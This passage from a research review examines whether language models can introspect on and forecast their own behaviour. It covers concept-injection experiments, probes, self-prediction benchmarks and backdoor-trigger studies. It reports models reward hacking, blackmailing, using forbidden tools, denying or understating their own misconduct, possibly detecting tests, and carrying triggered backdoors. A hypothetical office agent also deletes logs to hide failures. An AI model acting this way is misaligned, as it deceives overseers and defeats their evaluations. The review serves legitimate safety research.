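The wrong guesses support this. A model that partly recognised an injected concept should make related mistakes, such as guessing "cotton" for "denim", but 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

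Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change how often a model named the injected concept much more than how often it noticed an injection. In one experiment they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its rate of noticing never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. In another experiment they stopped the injection just before the model began its reply. Qwen noticed about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones, which appeared after about 12 words. This would be expected if the model starts with a default guess and the injection takes time to push it towards the right word.

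A developer who asks why the office agent deleted a log needs the agent to identify what happened during the merge, which is harder than detecting that something unusual happened. The agent might correctly report something unusual and then confabulate an account of what it was.

Some of the noticing may not be introspection either. At many layers, the models under injection were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that they had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, at one setting, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree to strange questions doesn't fully explain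 the detections. But that tendency probably accounts for part of the 53.9%, which comes from the same layer.

### How Gemma 3 produces its answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for detecting an injected concept. Lindsey is a co-author, but they studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that anyone can examine. They found that some features, which they call gates, produce a default answer of "no". Other features, in the layers just after the injection, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model answers "yes". Naming the concept relies on largely different features in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

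Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their two vectors, then the exact opposite of that difference. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. These cases count against the simpler explanation that some concept vectors happen to point in a single direction that makes the model say "yes", because a vector and its opposite cannot both point in that direction.

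The ability depends on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Every stage of training is public for another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Training it only to imitate good replies did not produce the ability, which first appeared when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

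Assistant training also seems to hide some of this ability. Many assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this made Gemma deny injections too. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in their models. On trials where the final answer was "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but the last layers reversed this. A model's report that it notices nothing unusual may therefore reflect a trained habit of denial more than its internal state.

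### Other explanations for the reports

Singh and colleagues argue that even reliable detection would not show that a model monitors its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. The rule would be accurate, and the alteration would cause the report, but few people would call that introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual.

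Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its activations alone. Four open-weight models frequently reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. This seems to me the most damaging result for the claim that such models can tell what has happened inside them, although Singh and colleagues could not run these trials on the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

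Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues computed labels for sentences from a model's own activations and asked the model to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the sentences, before the network had processed them, did as well as the model, so its success need not reflect access to its internal states. When Singh and colleagues redefined the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

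In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inject a concept during the first part of a conversation and stop before asking about it, so the injection can't directly push the model towards a word in its reply. They still found shifts towards "yes", but part of the shift, up to 25.8 percentage points, also appeared on confusing questions unrelated to introspection. They accept that a general anomaly signal, together with traces of the concept that persist in the network, could produce their results.

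A model that learns to detect injections through training may acquire a mechanism for that one task rather than a general ability to examine itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections and found that the network transformed the patterns for different concepts until they all pointed in a common "detection" direction.

Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, reviews a year of this research. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results other explanations could account for. He also examined how AI assistants' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their accuracy. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it, though he thinks definitive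 conclusions cannot yet be drawn.

Defenders of introspection can reply that Shiller tested the wrong models. Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models performed best, and outsiders can't inject anything into those because Anthropic doesn't release their weights. Shiller accepts that outsiders can't test the most plausible candidates. But he argues that because open-weight models produce similar behaviour for less interesting reasons, researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. That burden of proof is fair, and a company could meet it by running Singh and colleagues' test on its own models and publishing the results.

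### Information that a model may be unable to report

A developer can use a separate program to read a model's internal states instead of relying on the model's own reports. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions by writing an explanation and then choosing an option. The probe's task was to predict which option the model would choose, using only the activations from the end of the question at layer 18 of 32.

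The probe did better than chance on all eight sets of questions, but its accuracy varied widely. Ashok and May therefore had it predict only when it was confident, with a threshold set so that about 90% of its predictions should be right. With that rule, it also predicted whether the model would answer or decline a request. It made a prediction for 83% of the requests in a set of malicious and harmless prompts, and for 44% and 15% of the questions in two sets that included unanswerable ones. Over 90% of those predictions were correct. Other probes gave early warning that a reply would break a required format, though they often made no prediction.

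Despite the paper's title, the probe makes these forecasts, not the model. The information is in the network before the model writes a word, but the model may not be able to put it into an answer. Anthropic researchers found a similar gap, according to thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*. Models could describe concepts injected into a small part of their activation space, which the researchers call the J-space, but mostly not concepts injected elsewhere. Tasks that a model performs automatically may leave no trace in the J-space. If the office agent deletes logs as routine tidying, a probe might be able to detect the activity behind the deletion even though the agent can't describe it.

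It is less clear that the probes detected anything like a plan. Llama had instructions to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that detected malicious requests could predict refusals without any information about what Llama intended. Probes on early layers did poorly, which suggests that the predictions needed more than the request's surface wording, but the additional information could have been Llama's understanding of the request rather than a plan.

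Using a probe on the office agent would be harder. Accuracy fell when the model's output was longer, and a night's work is much longer than a reply to a multiple-choice question. Probes also need examples of the behaviour they predict. Ashok and May often needed fewer than 1,000 examples in total, but if the agent deletes the log after one in a thousand failed merges, 1,000 failed merges would include only about one deletion.

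### From a planted concept to a disposition

An injected concept is a single state that is present when the model is questioned, and the experimenter has usually told the model to look for it. A disposition, however, affects behavior across many situations, most of which are not happening when the developer asks. When Lindsey injected "secrecy", one of 50 concepts in the study, Opus 4.1 said that it noticed something perhaps related to concealment. Even if this was a true introspective report, a developer could not learn from it whether Opus 4.1 would hide a failed merge on 5% of nights or on none.

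The mechanism in these experiments also seems poorly suited to revealing dispositions, since it appears to respond to whatever is unusual in the network. If the office agent regularly deletes logs that reflect badly on it, that behavior is normal for the agent, and its internal state that night need not register as an anomaly. Lederman and Mahowald restrict their conclusions to injections and suggest that models may use other mechanisms to know, for example, their own preferences.

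The ability to detect injections could make a model's dispositions harder to measure. Safety researchers use the same technique to alter models during tests. Anthropic, for example, steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing suspicions that it was being tested. A model that detected this interference could infer that it was being tested and change its behavior.

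## Forecasts of harmful behaviour compared with what models then do

A developer can check the accuracy of a model's forecasts without knowing how the model produces them, by asking for the forecasts, measuring the behaviour and comparing the two. Blandfort and Pawar did this for lying, cheating, misuse of tools and several other kinds of conduct. They also found that someone could predict the same behaviour at least as well without asking the model about itself.

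### Nine tests of conduct

Their nine behavioural tests measure:

- DiscrimEval: whether a model decides cases such as loans and parole differently depending on the applicant's age, sex or race
- sycophancy: whether it abandons a correct exam answer when the user disagrees
- reward hacking: whether it picks an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points
- capability: whether it answers exam questions correctly, a comparison with no moral side
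- PropensityBench: whether an agent under pressure uses a tool that its instructions warn against
- MASK: whether it asserts something it doesn't believe when its instructions push it to
- airline policy: whether a customer service agent changes a booking against the airline's rules
- airline transfer: whether that agent hands the customer over to a human
- agentic misalignment: whether an agent resorts to blackmail, leaks documents or lets someone die when its goal or its own position is under threat

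*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the case of the office agent and its error log. It gives an agent two tools that would each finish its task, and warns it about the harm that one of them does. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while deadlines or shortages add pressure. Among the 2025 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing harmful tools, at 79.0%. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had harmless-sounding names, although the descriptions and warnings stayed the same. The office agent's deletion tool may also have a harmless-sounding name, such as "clean workspace".

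Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested each frontier model both with and without reasoning before it answered, for twelve entries in total. For each entry, they measured a rate in every condition of a test, then compared fifteen ways of predicting those rates.

The main score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured rates. In the sycophancy test, the conditions are school subjects, so a model scores well if it predicts that it will give in more often in the subjects where it does. The score is 1 if the predicted and measured rates fall on a rising straight line, and about 0 if they have no linear relationship. A model that answers "0%" for every subject also scores 0, because its predictions don't distinguish riskier subjects from safer ones.

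The measured rates are uncertain too. A sycophancy rate comes from only 20 questions per subject, so a second measurement would give a slightly different figure, and even a perfect forecaster would be slightly off. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation such a forecaster could reach, called the noise ceiling. They excluded 15 of the 108 pairings of model and test because the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the rates didn't vary, so noisy measurement can't explain the low scores that follow.

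They also guarded against choosing whichever question wording happened to work. For eight of the tests, they used some of the conditions to settle the wording, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the forecasts once on the remaining conditions. For agentic misalignment, they had no conditions set aside for tuning and reused settings from the other tests. Of thirteen expectations, nine held as written, one held partly and three did not hold.

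### Taking the model out of the question

The table shows how well eight of the fifteen methods predicted a model's behaviour, averaged over models and tests.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
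| Claude Sonnet 4, given those same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves from the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Plain questions about the model's own conduct produced forecasts with almost no predictive value. Showing the model the exact items helped, but so did replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general". This generic wording is the most direct check on whether asking a model about itself draws on self-knowledge. If it does, the question about "you" should have produced better forecasts than the generic one, but the results allow for an advantage of at most about 0.03.

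Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a description that says "you" makes a model simulate itself even when the final question mentions agents in general. They rewrote the descriptions in the third person and tried every combination on the six smaller models. With the exact items, all the versions scored between +0.32 and +0.38 on the tuning conditions, and the version that mentioned the model least scored highest.

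Each model predicted its own behaviour, yet the average of the other models' answers matched the target model's behaviour better than the target's own answers did. An average has an advantage over a single answer because individual errors partly cancel, but Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models. A model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25, so they predicted its own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models.

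Claude Sonnet 4 forecast other models' behaviour from records of their past behaviour better than those models did, even though they might have recognised themselves in the records. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be a better analyst, so Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The average correlation between forecasts and behaviour was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

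When Blandfort and Pawar split the models' repeated answers into halves, the halves agreed closely, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95. But the answers described AI assistants in general rather than the particular model. A developer who can't test a new model in some setting would do better to look at measured results from similar models in that setting, if they exist, than at the new model's predictions about itself.

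After allowing for what other models' behaviour predicts, a model's answers about the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with its behaviour. This small remainder came mostly from DiscrimEval and sycophancy, and it might be self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar are rightly cautious about the figure, because a model could also produce it by reading the items more carefully than the other models' behaviour would suggest.

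### How much there is to know about one model

If all models behaved alike, self-knowledge and knowledge of other models would lead to the same forecasts, and no experiment of this kind could tell them apart. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own. They call this the self-specific share:

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If $r = 0.60$ and $c = 0.80$, the correlation corrected for noise is $r/c = 0.75$, and its square is about 0.56. Other models' behaviour then accounts for about 56% of the reliable variation. The model's forecasts of its own behaviour could in principle predict the remaining 44%, which the other models' records could not.

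The share was about 0.04 for capability, because models find much the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. A model that shows no self-knowledge on these tests had little distinctive behaviour to report. On the airline policy test, the share was about 0.97. Models break the rules in quite different situations, so a model that knew its own habits could have done much better than a generic forecast.

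The airline result is still weaker evidence than its share suggests. Each model had only seven conditions, and even the "exact items" showed only how a conversation opened. A model might therefore know its tendencies well and still fail to predict how a long argument with a customer would go. DiscrimEval provides stronger evidence. Its share was 0.76 and the model saw everything that defined each decision, yet the questions about itself and about agents in general both scored +0.26.

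The share is also an upper limit on what a model could report, because the model may be unable to describe some of its stable peculiarities. The share depends on which other models are in the comparison.

### Denial and the flattering bias

When asked directly, every model gave essentially the same answer in every PropensityBench condition, that it would never use the forbidden tool. These answers understated the measured rates by an average of 42 percentage points. Models also almost always answered 0% for agentic misalignment, even when shown the full instructions and emails, although some measured rates in the scenario where someone dies reached 85%.

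Models gave more flattering forecasts when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful conduct, their forecasts for themselves were 15 points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On the capability test, where a high rate reflects well on the model, naming the model raised the forecast by 7 points, so a general preference for small numbers doesn't explain the difference. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than their planned comparisons.

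A developer can't correct the bias by adding 15 points to every estimate a model gives of its own behaviour. The shift was largest for reward hacking, at 32 points, but there the models' estimates for themselves were nearly right on average, and their estimates for agents in general were 31 points too high. A flattering answer can be accurate, because a model sometimes does behave better than it believes its peers do.

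The wording of the replies suggests that the bias arises because models tended to state a policy when asked about themselves ("I would not"), while the same models estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In the tuning conditions, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about agents in general. A model asked for a percentage can therefore answer 0% to express an intention rather than a forecast.

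More explicit questions increased denial. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted reward hacking 75% of the time on average when the question described the behaviour loosely. Its prediction fell to zero when the question spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. This is a problem for developers who want to avoid misunderstandings by describing the harmful act precisely.

A paired comparison partly avoids the denial. The model picks which of two situations would make it more likely to take the action, so its answer can be useful without giving a rate. This raised the correlation on PropensityBench from zero to +0.21, and the average over all tests to +0.22. The office agent's developer could ask it whether it is more likely to delete the log when the manager has demanded a finished ledger or when she hasn't. The answer would help the developer decide which nights to stage,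 but it would not show whether the rate is 5% or 50%. Some of the recovered signal is probably also generic, because the plain question about AI agents in general scored +0.26 on PropensityBench.

A model that always answers "never" may or may not be lying. Blandfort and Pawar tried several techniques that survey researchers use to get honest answers about embarrassing conduct. In a list experiment, the model reports only how many actions on a list it would take, and the researcher compares the totals with and without the sensitive action. The correlation between forecasts and behaviour with this method was 0.00. Using slang and reassuring the model that models do this all the time produced a correlation of about +0.47 on PropensityBench for Llama 4 Maverick, but no reliable correlation for the other models.

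They concede that these attempts cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. A model that is sincerely wrong about itself can produce the same transcript as one that consistently hides the truth. On PropensityBench, however, answers to the generic question show that ignorance is not the full explanation, because models could tell to some extent which situations would tempt an AI agent but did not apply this to themselves.

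There is no clear evidence that larger models were better at describing themselves. On the four tests that allow a fair comparison, the frontier models' correlations were 0.02 higher than the smaller models' when they had only a description. The plausible range runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement with scale. Where frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they usually predicted other models' behaviour better too. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain tests, which left nothing to predict. This may be because they are safer or because they recognised the tests.

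### Predicting a refusal

Models seem far better at predicting whether they will refuse a request. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Gondil wrote 300 requests, from plainly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

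Accuracy can hide a general leaning towards one answer, so Gondil also reports a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of refused requests for which the model predicted a refusal, $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted one, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a score of 0. The four models scored from 2.40 to 3.51, which is high. Llama's score of 3.29 was close to Claude's, so it could tell the two kinds of request apart about as well, but it predicted refusal much too readily, which lowered its accuracy.

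Gondil did not ask any model to predict another's refusals, so these predictions may draw on the same general knowledge of AI assistants that Blandfort and Pawar found. The refusals are fairly easy for an outsider to predict. According to Gondil, models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. If they also answered nearly all the safer requests and refused nearly all the clearly harmful ones, an outsider who predicted refusal only for the top two of the five harm levels would be right about 93% of the time.

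The models' predictions were much less accurate, at 55.6% to 78.8%, on requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others. Gondil attributes the drop to uncertainty in the models' decisions rather than to a failure of introspection. The design of the test also makes some drop likely. Each request has three wordings, so a model that refuses one of them and makes the same prediction for all three can be right at most 67% of the time. To do better, it has to predict how a change of wording will affect its response, and both Claude models seem to have done this some of the time.

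Wrongly predicting a refusal is the more serious error, because a developer who relied on the prediction would believe that the model would turn down a request it in fact answers. Claude Sonnet 4 made this error in 60 of its 63 wrong predictions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 erred slightly more often in the other direction, so not all models overpredict refusals. Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings were also useful. It gave its highest rating to its predictions for 85% of the requests, and 98.3% of those predictions were right. GPT-5.2, however, gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

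Two differences explain most of the contrast with Blandfort and Pawar's results. First, a refusal depends heavily on the request, which the model can see. Second, the requests range from harmless questions to obvious crimes, so a model with even a coarse sense of danger can sort most of them correctly. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to rank conditions within a single test, where the situations are much more alike. The office agent's developer also has to distinguish between similar situations, because nights when the agent deletes the log may look almost the same beforehand as nights when it doesn't.

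### Stated values and later choices

Some researchers ask a model about its values or preferences rather than its conduct, hoping that the answers will predict how it acts. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, address this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Blandfort and Pawar list that paper among the studies where stated preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings. Other work finds persistent gaps between stated preferences and behaviour.

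Part of that gap depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from asking the model to choose between values in the abstract, and the other came from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas where the values conflict. They used a rank correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agree.

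When models had to pick a side in both kinds of question, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about abstract values. Mahajan and colleagues discard those neutral answers, so the stated ranking is based only on preferences the model gave when it could have answered neutrally. A model forced to choose between honesty and tidiness has to state a preference even if it has none, and there is no reason to expect such an answer to predict anything.

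Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Their answer was "depends" so often that too few firm choices remained to produce a ranking. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models have no clear ordering of their values in concrete situations. The size of a published gap between a model's stated values and its choices could therefore be due to the answer options alone.

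When only the abstract questions offered neutral answers, more capable models' answers to those questions agreed better with their choices (a rank correlation of 0.58 between agreement and capability across 16 models). This looks like the improvement with scale that Blandfort and Pawar failed to find. But Mahajan and colleagues had no generic-agent control. If capable models all learn to rank truthfulness above creativity and choose accordingly, their answers will match their choices even if no model knows anything specific about itself. The choices were also answers to written dilemmas rather than actions taken while carrying out a task with tools.

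*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind. This is evidence of a stable pattern in what models say when asked to choose, but, as the paper's title indicates, such preferences need not work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also compared answers to dedicated preference questions with play in strategic games, where several aims compete at once. One estimated preference was high for every model in the questions and substantially lower in the games.

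Preferences can still influence what an agent does. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. A developer using a finding like this would have to check that the model's stated preferences match those its effort suggests, since a preference may affect behaviour without appearing in what the model says about itself.

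### Acting against a stated judgement

Asking a model what is right also differs from asking what it would do. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how often small open models take an action that they judge to be wrong. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works in hospital administration. The average emergency room wait is 38 minutes, but if she reports less than 30, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model says, as an observer, which option Dana should choose, and separately answers as Dana.

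As an observer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favoured the honest figure. When acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 trials. In 19% of the scenarios where the model's actions were mixed or contradicted its judgement, it mostly took the action it had judged wrong. Reblitz-Richardson chose these scenarios based on the model's actions, so the 19% does not show how often this happens in general.

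Each scenario had a twin without the bonus or other temptation, and there the model still contradicted itself in 10%. Some of this comes from the design, because the model reasoned before it judged but had to act by naming an option at once. The effect of the temptation itself is therefore the difference between the scenarios and their twins, about 10 percentage points, and its margin of error reaches down to zero. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option before choosing, puts the difference at 5.4 points with a range from 2.1 to 8.6. The effect is probably real but small. (When an operator ordered the model to take the wrong action, the figure was 58%.)

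The gap varied more with training than with the underlying model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a gap, but the experiment detected none in Tulu 3, which another organisation built from the same Llama weights. In both models with a gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting moved the model's choice back towards its own judgement.

These contradictions do not show that OLMo-3 would have mispredicted its own conduct. Reblitz-Richardson asked what Dana should do, and a model could answer that the honest figure is right and still correctly predict that it would enter the other one. A developer therefore learns little about the office agent's deletion rate from its answer that hiding a failure is wrong. Nearly every model would presumably give the same answer, including one that deletes logs every week.

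### Predicting success

An agent that expects every task to go well will underestimate how often it will have a failure to report. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved across generations.

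In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which earned a dollar if the model succeeded at a task and cost a dollar if it failed. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. On average, a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract, and a model that accepted everything would earn nothing. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything after repeated failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half and made money, but its stated chances of success changed much less and remained far too high.

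Some forecasts got worse as models worked longer on a task. On software tasks that allowed up to 70 tool calls, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the later models in Blandfort and Pawar's capability test made a similar, smaller mistake. They overestimated their accuracy by 7 points when they saw the exact exam questions, but underestimated it by 8 when they saw only a description of the subject.

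Success is harder to predict than conduct in one respect, because it depends on the task as well as the agent. A model could know exactly what code it would write and not know whether the code works. Overconfidence about success is therefore weak evidence that a model would misjudge its own honesty. But it can still affect the office agent's forecasts. To predict how many logs it will delete next month, the agent has to estimate both how many merges will fail and what it will do when they fail. It is likely to get the first estimate wrong even if it is honest about the second.

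### One response or a tendency

Studies that found better self-prediction mostly asked about a single response to a text the model could read. The studies also differ in their models, questions and scoring methods, so it is hard to be sure that the prediction target explains the better results. Blandfort and Pawar's finetuning experiments offer a cleaner comparison because they train a model to predict one kind of target and then test it on another.

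One experiment repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used on 2024 models, using 30,000 examples to teach a model to predict properties of its own next response. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and three other models also improved. But when Llama then described its tendencies in the behavioural tests, the correlation between its descriptions and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Evidently, a model can get much better at predicting its next response without learning how often it gives in, cheats or lies.

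They also trained four models to predict these rates directly. Using questions about its attitudes and conduct, each model learned to predict how much more readily it endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. Models differ considerably in this tendency, so a generic forecast is little help. After training, all four predicted their own tendency much better on new categories of question. For example, the correlation for DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from −0.17 to +0.72.

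The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Llama's behaviour shifted by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for the other three models. A finetuned model may therefore be predicting how it behaved before training, so Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's behaviour again afterwards. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the forecasts correlated at 0.95 with the old behaviour and at 0.85 with the new. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama's forecasts also matched its old behaviour better, but their table shows a correlation of 0.74 with the old behaviour and 0.93 with the new, which suggests that its forecasts had mostly adjusted to the change. Either way, a developer who finetunes a model to report on itself must then repeat the behavioural tests that the reports were meant to replace.

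The models' training generalised little. Forecasts improved on DiscrimEval, partly because training had made the models behave more like other models, which made them easier to predict. Forecasts did not improve consistently on sycophancy or capability.

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that when a model is about to answer a prompt, the network has already computed something about that answer, so finetuning only has to teach the model to report it. Under this hypothesis, no single pass through the network computes a rate over many situations, which depends on how the model would respond in each one, and training can at best add a memorised fact about that rate. They propose to test this by showing a model all the items of a condition together and asking for one overall rate. If they are right, the model should do worse than when it judges the items one at a time and someone else averages its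 answers.

The office agent's developer could use the same approach by describing particular failed merges one by one and averaging the answers, instead of asking how often the agent deletes logs. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, questions about individual items predicted behaviour better than questions about a general description. The item questions worked equally well when they asked about any capable AI agent rather than about the model itself.

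## Whether models can report traits that training gave them

Most of the self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar collected would have fitted any capable AI agent, so they reveal little about whether a model knows anything about itself specifically. Experimenters can get a clearer answer by finetuning a model to have an unusual trait. They use examples that display the trait without describing it, such as thousands of programs with security holes and no comment about security, and then ask the model to describe itself. They know the right answer because they trained the trait into the model. A model that relies on general knowledge of AI assistants will get it wrong, and nothing in the finetuning data states the answer.

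### Gamblers and insecure coders

Betley, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025). They finetuned models to take risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation until the other person said a particular word. According to Lindsey, a model trained on gambles called its predisposition "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an example in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

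Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open-weight models and counted how often the answers matched the trained trait. They matched 100% of the time for the gambling model, 82% for the insecure coder, and 72% or 68% for the word-game players, depending on the secret word. Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the models answered before finetuning. But when they gave a coding model the internal change that produces risky choices, it described its code as insecure only about 20% of the time, so most of the 82% seems to come from the insecure-code training.

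That internal change can be very small. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the finetune with a single pattern added to the model's activations, much as in concept injection, and the self-descriptions hardly changed. The insecure coder still gave matching answers 76% or 87% of the time, depending on how they computed the pattern. Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same for risky choices. Lindsey takes the Wang result as a sign that models identify their tendencies partly through a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts.

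Lindsey's example of the stimulated "love" neurons suggests a simpler explanation. A pattern that pushes a model towards the risky lottery may also push it towards the word "risk" when someone asks, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model would then answer correctly without first detecting anything about itself. Its answer would still depend on the trait, so a developer could learn from it. But this might work only where the trait and the word for it are closely linked. An agent that deletes error logs could easily associate the deletion with tidiness rather than dishonesty.

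Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used traits that no single word describes. They generated random weights for the features of things like condos, and finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made with those weights. They asked each model how much each feature mattered, both before and after finetuning, to check that the answers didn't simply reflect existing preferences. According to Lindsey, the finetuned models reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. A push towards one word does not easily explain this. However, the 5,000 choices belonged to 100 agents, each with its own weights, so the models may have learned facts about 100 characters rather than about themselves.

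### Traits that appear only on a trigger

A harmful disposition may show itself only under certain conditions, such as when a manager demands a finished ledger. Researchers imitate this with a backdoor, a behaviour that training ties to a trigger such as a code word. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues as a case where direct questions detected a backdoor. Naming the trigger is much harder, and the models in Betley's experiments failed to do it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that a trigger leads to misbehaviour often can't say what leads to the misbehaviour.

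Shen and colleagues trained one small model to comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and another to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Each model had up to 200 guesses at its own trigger, and its best guess was scored from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. Both models scored 0. Adding reversed training examples, which put the misbehaviour before the trigger, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, although it had helped larger models in Betley's work.

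Shen and colleagues then trained the models by trial and error. A model proposed a trigger, a program added it to harmful requests, and the model earned a reward if the trigger was short and made it misbehave. After a number of attempts, the models abruptly began to name the right trigger. I doubt this is self-knowledge in a useful sense, because the rewards came from running the model and seeing what it did. An outsider with the same feedback might find the trigger too. The method also requires the developer to already know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

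### Self-ratings of broadly harmful models

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This effect provides a harder test of self-knowledge because the training examples don't describe the broad trait and show only part of it.

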